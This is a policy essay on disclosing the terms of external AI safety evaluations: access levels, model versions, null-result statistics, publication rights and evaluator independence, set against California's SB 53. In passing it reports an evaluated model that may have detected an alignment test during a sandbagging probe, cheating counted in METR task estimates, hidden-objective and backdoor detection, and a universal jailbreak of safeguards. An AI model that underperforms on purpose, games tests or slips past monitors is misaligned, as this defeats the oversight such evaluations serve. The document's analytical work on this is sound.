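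If accurate, this entry complies with the law on any plausible reading and discloses much more than its text requires. Readers can also see that the finding on loss of control is based on a short test of an older version, which the minimal entry would have concealed.

The act encourages disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice, but gives developers little reason to write the second entry. If any specific statement in it turned out to be wrong, the ban on misleading statements would apply, subject to the good-faith exception, whereas "to a limited extent" is almost impossible to disprove. A developer that used no external evaluators could comply by saying so in one sentence.

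### How the wording became so short

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill that would have required developers to hire outside auditors. He then asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley to propose a better approach. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

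The group wanted the public to know how rigorous an external evaluation was, including "the time and depth of pre-deployment access provided", and how independent it was, including whether the developer paid the evaluator. It reasoned that people may take such tests, perhaps wrongly, as assurances of safety, a concern that applies to any test that finds no problem. It also regarded transparency as a means to accountability that often needs separate verification, an approach it called "trust but verify".

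*SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis for a hearing on 16 July, presents the group's case for third-party assessment. Outside evaluators outnumber any internal team, have more varied backgrounds, and have no commercial ties to the developer. That last advantage disappears when the developer pays for the test or controls what the evaluator may publish, so the group asked for disclosure about independence.

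The July 2025 bill would have made these recommendations mandatory. A developer would have had to disclose the time and extent of access it gave any third party that assessed the model under contract, and whether that party was independent. The developer would also have had to disclose any constraints on the assessment or on the evaluator's freedom to tell the public or government officials about it. This came close to requiring a full account of access terms. The main gap was that the bill covered only third parties under contract with the developer, so a government institute testing under a looser arrangement might not have been covered.

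At the July hearing, the committee presented amendments that added annual independent audits starting in 2030. The auditor would have checked whether the developer followed its own safety protocol, with access to any materials reasonably necessary to do so. The developer would have kept the full report, and the auditor would have sent the Attorney General a high-level summary, which the public could not have requested. The public would have seen only anonymised, aggregated information in an annual state report.

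On 26 August, Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework* (2025) still listed the audit duty among the sections of SB 53. Amendments dated 5 September removed it and much else. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), for the 11 September hearing, says the bill was narrowed to address opponents' concerns.

| Subject | Bill in July 2025, with committee amendments | SB 53 as enacted |
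|---|---|---|
| Time and extent of evaluators' access | Public disclosure | Only "the extent" of involvement |
| Whether the evaluator was independent | Public disclosure | No express duty |
| Limits on the test or on what the evaluator may reveal | Public disclosure | No express duty |
| Evaluator's name and the model version tested | No express duty | No express duty |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
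| Whistleblower protection for outside evaluators | Yes | No |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The final wording resembles a request from the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, their July letter asked the legislature to drop the new transparency report and let developers rely on existing model cards, which would describe evaluations and any "involvement" of outside assessors in general terms. The act kept the report but lets a model card serve as one, requires only summaries, and refers to outside assessors' involvement. The resemblance suggests that the trade groups got more of what they wanted on this point than the other side did, though it doesn't prove that their letter produced the wording.

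### Whether the duty is too weak

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without a robust requirement for third-party verification, the state may enforce the act only in fairly egregious cases. Enforcement depends on someone noticing that a report is wrong. A false release date is easy to spot, but a flattering description of an external test is hard to spot unless the evaluator objects, which its contract may forbid. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scores the act against ten governance principles, finds only partial or vague alignment, and calls the regime "foundational but limited".

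Brundage and colleagues noted that Google DeepMind often mentions third-party assessment without naming the organisations that carried it out. SB 53 does not require the company to name them.

Supporters of a light duty can point to public comments on the expert group's draft, in which several respondents described auditing as an immature field with no settled standards and too little access to models. Forcing every large developer to buy an audit might have produced superficial audits. Opponents of the bill also warned that detailed disclosures would help attackers and competitors. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, objected even to explaining redactions, because the explanations could expose business-sensitive strategies or weaknesses. Anthropic backed the bill and praised it for requiring disclosure instead of the technical mandates in SB 1047. It argued that a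 legal minimum would stop companies from cutting back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

The immaturity of auditing is a good reason to delay audits but a poor reason to drop the disclosure of access terms, because a developer can state that an evaluator had the model for five days without any auditing industry. The security argument has little force against publishing the length of a test, and the bill already allowed redactions for security and trade secrets. Anthropic's argument about competition supports the July clause, because a duty on all large developers would have removed the competitive disadvantage of admitting to a short test.

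Restoring the July clause and extending it to evaluators without contracts would give readers most of what they need, and adding the evaluator's name and the model version would give them much of the rest. None of this would require a new audit regime. The legislature would probably have to make these changes, since the act gives no agency express power to define "extent". The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of frontier models and their developers.

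### New York, Illinois and federal law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the version that passed both houses of the state legislature in 2025 required independent audits of compliance, arguably the most significant difference from California's SB 53 as it stood at the time. Unlike SB 53, that version did not require a transparency report for each deployed model. New York later amended the act, so these 2025 comparisons are not a reliable guide for developers deciding what to publish about external evaluators.

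Illinois' SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. Such an audit differs from an external evaluation because the auditor may check whether a company followed its procedures without ever testing the model. A developer should therefore not present an audit as evidence that outsiders looked for a dangerous capability and failed to find it. California's abandoned clause also shows that a law can require an audit while keeping its contents almost entirely private. Anyone drafting a disclosure under an audit law should check whether the public receives the auditor's report or a summary, and whether it must describe what the auditor could see.

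Federal law could displace some of these duties. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The act also lets developers meet its incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard, if the Office of Emergency Services has designated one. That option does not cover the transparency report, so developers would still have to summarise evaluators' involvement. For those who want more disclosure, the larger risk is a national law that copies SB 53 and overrides state laws. It would extend the summary requirement to the whole country but could remove stronger duties elsewhere, such as the audits in Illinois.

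## Describing the model version, the information and the time given

The EU code lists four headings for access terms and California's law lists none, so whoever drafts a disclosure has to decide which details to include. One way to decide is to ask whether leaving a detail out would change what a reader concludes from the test. By that standard, nearly every disclosure needs to state the checkpoint, the safeguards, the depth of access, the dates, and the information, computing power and engineering help given to the evaluators.

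### The version and its safeguards

Before releasing a model, a developer saves many checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular points in training. The disclosure should identify the checkpoint that the evaluator tested and describe what the developer changed afterwards. Charnock and colleagues point out in their January 2026 paper on expanding access that a model may change a lot in the last weeks before release. An evaluator who starts early gets more time, but with an older version of the model. If the disclosure names only the product, readers will apply the result to the released version, which outsiders may not have tested.

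The same checkpoint can behave differently in different settings. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. A new tool, a looser filter or a changed system prompt can materially alter the risk while the model stays the same. Results can also depend on which company hosts the model. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), warns that hosts may serve the same model with different limits on text length or at lower numerical precision. It advises evaluators to compare a small sample of their results with published scores and investigate any large gap.

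The disclosure should state which safeguards the tested version had, such as refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and instructions in the system prompt. Otherwise, readers may think the model is incapable of something that a filter blocked, or that an attack that worked on an unfiltered version would also work on the public product. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports also give the number of samples that refusals compromised.

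METR (2026) reported that for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided "both the final checkpoint and a 'railfree' version". The term "final checkpoint" is enough to identify the first model version. "Railfree" presumably means without the usual guardrails, but a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI had removed the refusal training, the filters or both.

The UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-5.5 shows why the date of a safeguard also matters. The institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that gets past safeguards across many prompts. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final set because of a configuration problem in the deployed version, according to The Decoder. Reporting only that the institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards would be true, but would omit that it broke an earlier set and did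 not confirm that the final one worked.

### What the evaluator could see

Without a list of each kind of access, a reader cannot tell which hidden behaviours the evaluator could have found.

In Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, deeper access changed how the result could be interpreted. Apollo indicated to the model that high scores might lead to the loss of some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which suggests that it was not sandbagging. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and OpenAI reports that 52% of the reasoning samples contained moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison runs. The model may have behaved well because it recognised the test, and an evaluator who saw only the answers would have missed the evidence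 for this.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an experiment in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team with only API access did not. This comparison cannot show whether the weights or the training data mattered, because the successful team had both, so a disclosure should list them separately.

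### What the developer told the evaluator

Charnock and colleagues sort non-public information into four types and describe three levels of disclosure for each. "Dual-use" material has both legitimate and harmful uses.

| Type of information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Excluded sources, dual-use topics included, model specification, areas covered in fine-tuning | Share of dual-use material, and how much got past the filters | Detailed composition, methods of selecting and generating data, controlled searches of the datasets |
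| Deployment | System prompt, tools and permissions | Non-public tool configurations, text-generation settings | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Internal evaluations | Assertions about the results, including conflicting ones | Methods, sample sizes, confidence intervals | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safety measures | List of measures, types of incident tracked, known vulnerabilities | Design, thresholds and performance of filters | Direct access to filters, refusal-training data, rules on employees' access |

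This information affects how an evaluator interprets a failure. An evaluator who has the system prompt, for example, can check whether the model was unable to answer a dangerous question or was following an instruction not to.

Readers also need to know whether the evaluator checked the developer's claims or accepted them without checking. In one earlier evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance is useful, but much weaker than sharing the internal reports. A disclosure should distinguish between documents the evaluator read, written answers to its questions, and assurances. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR listed a setup guide for third-party assessors and updated answers to a questionnaire about OpenAI's key claims, so a reader can see that the answers came from the developer. The drafter should also list any information the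 evaluator requested but did not receive.

### Dates, computing power and engineering help

The disclosure should give the start and end dates and the number of working days for each version of the model. If an evaluator had the public version for four weeks but the helpful-only version for just the last three days, "four weeks of access" is misleading. The dates also show whether the evaluator finished before the developer decided to release the model.

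Readers who don't know how long a test lasted cannot tell whether the evaluator had time to look for less obvious problems. Charnock and colleagues argue that in three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. METR's list for GPT-5.6 Sol is quite specific about depth and information but includes no dates or number of days.

Computing power can matter as much as time. The UK AI Security Institute tested models on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. OpenAI reports that performance improved by up to 59% when the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI concludes that such a score describes performance under that budget, not the most the model can do. If a disclosure omits the budget, readers may well mistake the score for the model's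 limit. The drafter should also state any rate limit and whether the evaluator reached it.

Engineering help matters because a model's performance on long tasks depends on the harness, the software that gives it tools and keeps track of its work. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's long cyber tasks when the harness condensed earlier steps to preserve the relevant context. An evaluator who didn't know this might have underestimated the model. OpenAI now gives evaluators guidance on getting the strongest performance, and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent. Such help makes a failure to find a capability more convincing as evidence that the model lacks it, but it also gives the developer some influence over the test, so readers should know about it.

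### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three access levels (AL). Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box: API, checkpoints, helpful-only version, chain of thought, filters on or off | Grey-box: adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks tokens, token probabilities, filter responses | White-box: adds full activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective, full access to filters |
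| Information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates, or new models that pose little systemic risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |
| Claimed match in the EU code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" processes |

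The information labels are approximate. AL1 includes the design and performance of the safety filters, which the taxonomy classes as substantial information, and AL2 adds nothing on training data. The description of time is also inconsistent. The text describes AL1 evaluators as having too little time to repeat tests or design their own, yet AL1 and AL2 have the same minimum number of days. A drafter who cites a level should therefore give that number too.

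The last row is based on the EU code's definition of "appropriate", which allows for three standards. Charnock and colleagues argue that AL1 is the least a signatory must provide, partly because the code already requires signatories to give evaluators who test after release the chain of thought and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They reason that providing these before release should cost about the same and carry similar security risks, so the code probably requires them then too.

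This is a reasonable reading, but no regulator has adopted it. The authors acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation and that meeting one of the three standards may not be enough to comply. AL1 also excludes fine-tuning, so it looks too low to meet the code's elicitation standard for any model that attackers could fine-tune. "Best practice" means accepted practice among developers, but few evaluations seem to have met AL1's time requirement.

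Charnock and colleagues surveyed public reports and found that outside evaluators usually had days rather than weeks, inconsistent model access, and limited information that they often couldn't verify. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, had one week. No company appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days or more than minimal information about training data, and no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. Some companies had offered deeper access, though. OpenAI had at times offered fine-tuning and token probabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic had let the British and American government institutes test several versions of their safety filters.

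By these criteria, a one-week test does not reach AL1, however deep the access is. The survey predates METR's employee-like access at Anthropic and covers only published terms, so actual access may have been better. The authors believed developers could already offer AL2 without significant security risks.

### What a single level hides

Suppose one evaluator gets full activations for four days and no internal documents. Another gets outputs and chain of thought for eight weeks, along with complete reports of the developer's own tests. If the developer labels each outside evaluation by its strongest feature, both are AL3. If it uses the weakest feature, the first falls below AL1 and the second is AL1.

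Neither label is much help. The first evaluator might find traces of a backdoor inside the model but would hardly have time to design a test for it. The second could check the developer's internal results thoroughly but would probably miss the backdoor. Charnock and colleagues describe their taxonomy as a menu and accept that a company need not offer the same level in every respect. A developer that uses the levels should state a separate one for model access, information and time.

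People also disagree about how far one kind of access can replace another. Charnock and colleagues, who generally reject such trades, allow that token probabilities or better documentation can partly offset a short test. Goyal and colleagues tested a related question. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how much of the target model each could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. The results depended on the task:

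- For estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access.
- For detecting whether a developer had swapped a model's real response for another, deeper access was decisive.
- For detecting lies by large language models, the first hidden layer the auditor could see was crucial and further layers added little. On kinds of lies that were not in its training data, deeper access did not always help, but a larger auditor did.

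The first two experiments used small classifiers, and none of the three tested for dangerous capabilities, so the results can't show how many extra days would make up for missing activations. But they suggest that the same terms may be generous for one test and inadequate for another. If an evaluator tested for both biological risk and deception, the disclosure should describe the terms for each separately.

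### Grading the assessment as well as the access

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AAL), which are easy to confuse with the access levels. An AAL indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. It depends on the auditors' access, but also on their methods, their independence and how far they relied on the company's word. The higher levels cover the whole company as well as its models.

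| Level | Length | Typical access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, chain of thought, some internal information | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, internal documents, staff interviews | Problems in areas they didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
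| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

An evaluator might have AL3 access to one model for five weeks and run only standard benchmarks. Despite the excellent access, the assurance would be AAL-1 at most. The lowest levels of the two scales also don't match, because an AAL-1 audit includes access to logits, which the access taxonomy classifies as grey-box.

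In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. A developer should therefore be wary of implying that a short test through an API provides more than limited assurance.

Two of their suggestions would improve even an ordinary disclosure. Their sample conclusion for AAL-1 states the three-week length and the API access in the same sentence as the null result, so anyone who quotes the full sentence also quotes the terms. They also want findings to state the conditions they depend on and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. For example, a developer could write that a result stops applying once the model has internet access.

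### What existing reporting formats cover

A drafter can borrow much of the technical part from two reporting formats published in mid-2026. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines information about models, benchmarks and individual test runs into one record. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote the other for third-party evaluators who run automated tests.

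| Item | *Evaluation Cards* fields | Network's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Model name and identifier | Model version |
| Host | Hosting platform and software, both optional | Provider and known details of how it served the model |
| Safeguards | No dedicated field | On or off, with a reason; any jailbreak methods used |
| Settings | Temperature (randomness), maximum output length and others | Similar settings, plus reasoning effort and number of trials |
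| Evaluator's relationship to the developer | First-party, third-party, collaborative or other | Assumes a third party |
| Date | When the test ran, optional | Timestamps in the logs |
| Days of access | No dedicated field | Not covered |
| Information from the developer | No dedicated field | Not covered |

The network's document covers safeguards better, and *Evaluation Cards* is better on who ran the test. The gaps in the last two rows probably reflect what the formats are for. Anyone running a benchmark on a released model can use it for as long as they like, so the number of days of access hardly matters, but it matters a great deal for an unreleased model. The network also excludes tests of safeguards, agents and human uplift (how much a model helps a person do something), which are among the tests developers most often want from outsiders. OpenAI's playbook adds the token budget, number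 of attempts and harness, but its reporting list omits what the developer told the evaluator and how many days the evaluator had.

Reuel and colleagues analysed about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outsider had reported, outsiders filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic fields, and developers filled in none. Most of these results are ordinary benchmark scores, so the figures may not hold for dangerous-capability tests, but they suggest that developers rarely volunteer such details.

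### How much a null result can show

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to complete a dangerous task *n* times and it always fails. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If all 20 attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on the model's success rate is about 14%, or one in seven. With 300 failed attempts, the bound falls to about 1%. Even a 1% success rate may not be reassuring, because someone who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Whether that matters depends on how much time and money each attempt takes and whether the attacker could recognise a success.

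The access terms affect how many attempts an evaluator can make. Suppose a rate limit allows ten long attempts a day, and two evaluators both report that they found nothing. If one had four days, it could make 40 attempts, which would put an upper bound of about 7% on the success rate. If the other had 20 days, it could make 200 attempts, which would lower the bound to about 1.5%.

Attempts also have to be independent. If an evaluator runs ten tasks 30 times each, the model may fail a given task for the same reason every time. In the worst case, the evaluator learns no more from the 300 attempts than from one attempt at each task. If the ten tasks are a random sample of the relevant ones, the bound on the share of tasks the model can do is about 26%. A disclosure should therefore give the number of different tasks and the number of attempts at each.

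The bound applies only to the version the evaluator tested, with the elicitation it used, because *p* is the success rate of that combination. A later checkpoint has a different *p*, and so does the same checkpoint with its filters off, a larger token budget, a better harness or fine-tuning. More attempts with the original setup would not reveal the new rate. Readers can see what the bound leaves out only if the disclosure gives the checkpoint, safeguards, budget, harness and any fine-tuning. The bound also fails if the model was sandbagging, so readers need to know whether the evaluator could read the chain of thought.

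Results also depend on how the evaluator defines success. METR estimated the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that GPT-5.6 Sol completes 50% of the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. An evaluator who reports no successes should also explain what would have counted as one.

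In the earlier invented example, Harrow Biosecurity tested a model called Larkspur 3 for help with biological weapons. Its null result could read:

> Harrow gave Larkspur 3 one attempt at each of 300 tasks, and two biologists judged that none of the answers would give a novice usable help. If the tasks are representative, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. Harrow used the helpful-only version of the release checkpoint, with all filters off and a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt. It read the chain of thought and found no signs of deliberate underperformance. It could not fine-tune the model.

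A reader who is worried about attackers with fine-tuning access can see from the last sentence that the 1% figure does not cover them.

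## Describing publication rights, payment and independence

Harrow's null result is much weaker evidence if its contract with the developer would have prevented it from publishing the opposite result. A disclosure therefore also needs to cover the publication terms, meaning what the evaluator may publish, who reviews it first and what the developer may remove. It should also cover payment and any other ties between the two organisations.

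NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess.

### Confidentiality agreements

An evaluator who tests an unreleased model usually signs a confidentiality agreement. This is reasonable, since the evaluator may see trade secrets and security measures, but some agreements cover far more. OpenAI's published contract excerpts classify the agreement's own terms as confidential. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes another contract under which evaluators may need a company's consent to include confidential information in their reports.

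A broad confidentiality agreement can make a model look safer without hiding any bad results, because an evaluator that found no problems may not be allowed to say that it had only three days for testing. The simplest remedy is a contract clause listing facts that are never confidential: the dates, the model version, the kinds of access, the payment and the publication terms.

Some agreements also restrict which sources an evaluator may use. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including Apollo Research, for a first round of embedded evaluations. According to Apollo's account of its terms, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps rumours out of the report, but it gives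 OpenAI some control over facts that only employees could reveal, such as a safety procedure that staff routinely skip. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, which partly makes up for the restriction.

Interviews also depend on employees being willing to talk. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Whoever is right, evaluators who rely on interviews should report what protection the developer promised the interviewees.

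Evaluators without a contract still have to follow the terms of service for ordinary users. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) warns that broad readings of these terms, which may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", can deter people from looking for flaws. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that researchers who probe models also risk losing access or facing legal threats. Stanford CRFM wants developers to offer a safe harbour, a commitment not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules of engagement. A disclosure should state whether the evaluator had a safe harbour.

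### Review before publication

A developer that reads a report before publication can correct errors, such as a misunderstanding about which filter was on. It can also delay the report until after a launch or press for milder wording, and an evaluator that hopes to test the next model has a reason to agree.

"The developer reviewed this report" can mean that the developer commented on it or that it had to approve it. Anthropic's practice includes both. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, evaluation criteria, conclusions and what they publish. With new evaluators, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while they establish a working relationship. Readers would want to know which arrangement applied, because a developer can block a report by not responding only if it has a right of approval.

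A right to comment can work much like a right to block publication if the review has no deadline. The EU code limits publication delays to 30 business days in most cases for evaluators who test a model after release, but sets no such limit for those who test before release.

### What the developer may remove

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed limits on what a developer may redact from the reports of embedded evaluators. As Charnock and colleagues summarise them in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the developer could remove four kinds of information:

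- security-sensitive information
- legally privileged information
- commercially sensitive information
- confidential information belonging to third parties

It could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

These limits would stop the crudest censorship, but they restrict the developer's reasons for a redaction, not its effect. Suppose an evaluator finds that a developer's monitoring system misses a third of what its AI agents do. That figure is the finding, but it is also security-sensitive because it could help an attacker. The developer could remove it for a permitted reason and leave readers with the statement that monitoring "could be improved". A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.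 Much therefore depends on who decides whether a passage falls under one of the four headings.

In the negotiations that followed, the companies sought less generous terms than the proposal, at least at first. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this description did not accurately characterise all its discussions. By 8 October, its talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

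Apollo's terms with OpenAI are close to Amodei's limits. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. That permission is more useful than a right to disclose that there were "major" redactions. Removing one failure rate may leave a conclusion without support, even though it is a much smaller redaction than ten pages of network diagrams that readers may not need. Evaluators should therefore describe the kind of material removed and say whether readers can still check the conclusion.

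### Blocked findings and tests that nobody reports

Some contracts let the developer block publication of the findings entirely, rather than just redact them. The published record then contains mostly favorable findings, even if every report is honest.

Suppose an evaluator gets a null result 95% of the time when a model lacks a dangerous capability and 30% of the time when the model has it. If the evaluator publishes whatever it finds, a null result is useful evidence, because it is about three times as likely from a model without the capability as from a model with it (0.95 / 0.30).

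Suppose the developer commissions five independent tests and blocks every unfavourable result. If the model is dangerous, the chance that at least one of the five tests finds nothing is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If the model is safe, the chance is almost 100%. A reader who hears only that "an external evaluator found no dangerous capability" has learned little, because that announcement is just 1.2 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. The announcement would be alarming if the reader also knew that five tests had taken place and only one had led to published findings.

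A full list of tests, even without findings, protects readers from selective reporting. The list should include tests that the developer ended early and those whose results it blocked. It should also record when the developer chose to commission each test, because selection can begin before anyone signs a contract. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to arrange one-off reviews when they expect favourable findings.

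A result may go unpublished for reasons other than a poor score. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a collaboration that tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and published its method but no score. Google DeepMind staff emphasised in an accompanying post that Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. The main aim may have been to demonstrate the method. Without a stated reason, readers cannot tell whether the score was omitted because of that aim or because it was disappointing, so a disclosure should briefly explain why a result is missing.

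### Payment and other ties

Someone has to pay for a month of expert testing, and a fee alone does not invalidate the results. A more common problem is that the evaluator wants to be hired again. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators may soften their findings if they depend on the developer for future work or grow close to its staff.

The details of the payment show how strong this incentive is. A fixed fee is less worrying than one that depends on the result. The fee's share of the evaluator's income is more informative than the amount, since $200,000 could be half of a small non-profit's budget but a negligible part of a large consultancy's. Free computing power is also a form of payment. A developer's statement that it did not pay the evaluator does not establish independence, because the evaluator's reputation and donations may still depend on continued access to the newest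 models.

Personal ties also belong in the disclosure. An evaluator's staff may have worked for the developer, own shares in it or hope to join it. In other industries, inspectors may have to rotate between companies or wait before taking a job with a company they inspected. Charnock and colleagues argue that in AI, rotation would lose knowledge of a developer's systems and waiting periods would make recruitment harder. Excluding everyone with past connections would be impractical because so few people have the expertise, which makes disclosing and managing conflicts especially important.

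The AI Evaluator Forum calls its minimum operating conditions AEF-1, and it published further conditions for embedded assessments in 2026. Charnock and colleagues cite the 2026 conditions in support of these minimum terms:

- The evaluator keeps full editorial control over its report.
- It discloses and manages relevant conflicts of interest.
- It avoids significant commercial ties to the developer.
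- It accepts no payment or other reward that depends on the outcome.

An approval right like the one Anthropic reserves for new evaluators would be hard to reconcile with full editorial control. It is harder to judge whether commercial ties are "significant", but an evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer would have trouble meeting that condition. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments. They also recommend that the developer grant requests for further information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it share that reason with the evaluator.

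Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have signalled general support for embedded assessments, but this does not commit their companies to the forum's conditions. A developer that claims to follow AEF-1 should still state each term, because few readers will look up the standard.

A disclosure is also more useful if it states what the developer asked the evaluator to do. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three functions of outside assessments: confirming the developer's own work, testing its claims with different methods, and supplementing its staff or expertise. An evaluator that builds a test to the developer's specifications because the internal team is busy may do excellent work, but the result is a weaker check on the developer than a test the evaluator chose and designed itself.

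Disclosure only reveals the financial tie between a developer and its evaluator, while some proposals would remove it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls for developers to pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum could start. This would make an evaluator's verdict less dependent on one developer's money. But the Forum is the developers' own industry body, so readers would still need to know who chose the evaluator and who could refuse it further work.

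### Four degrees of disclosure

Charnock and colleagues describe four degrees of public disclosure for embedded assessments. In all four, they assume that the evaluator first shares its full findings privately with the developer. The scheme also fits ordinary tests.

| Degree | What the public learns | Main benefits | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not even that the review took place | Least risk of exposing vulnerabilities or secrets; developers may be more willing to take part | No public scrutiny, and no public pressure to fix problems |
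| A statement that a review occurred | The developer's name, the purpose and the dates | No review happens entirely out of sight; little risk to secrets | Readers may take participation as proof of good practice |
| A summary report | Scope, main findings, access received, limitations and recommendations | Readers can judge how much confidence the findings deserve; less work than a full report | Readers cannot check the evidence; the two sides may argue over what to include |
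| A detailed report | The same, plus methods, evidence, reasoning and unresolved questions; possibly the key contract terms | Outsiders can find gaps in the reasoning, and other evaluators can learn from the methods | More work, longer disputes over redactions and a greater risk of leaks |

Saying only that independent experts reviewed a company's safeguards can mislead more than saying nothing, because the experts may have found those safeguards badly inadequate. A company that publishes a summary can still report selectively. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a near miss, which a developer might want to leave out because nobody was harmed, although it revealed an important weakness.

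A contract for a summary or a detailed report could also contain an exit clause, which would let the developer block the findings as long as the public still learned the purpose and dates of the review. The clause could persuade a nervous developer to allow a review it would otherwise refuse. But once the developer uses it, the public receives only a statement that a review occurred, with its purpose and dates. From that statement alone, readers cannot tell whether the parties had planned to publish nothing more or the developer blocked a damaging report. If a contract contains an exit clause, the disclosure should include that fact and whether the developer used the clause.

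Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, which is also how often California's SB 53 requires summaries of internal risk assessments by default. The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction was material to its conclusions. The developer would then publish a response with a plan for the recommendations it accepted and reasons for rejecting any others, and would regularly report its progress. Charnock and colleagues also want guarantees that developers cannot block publication, which would rule out an exit clause.

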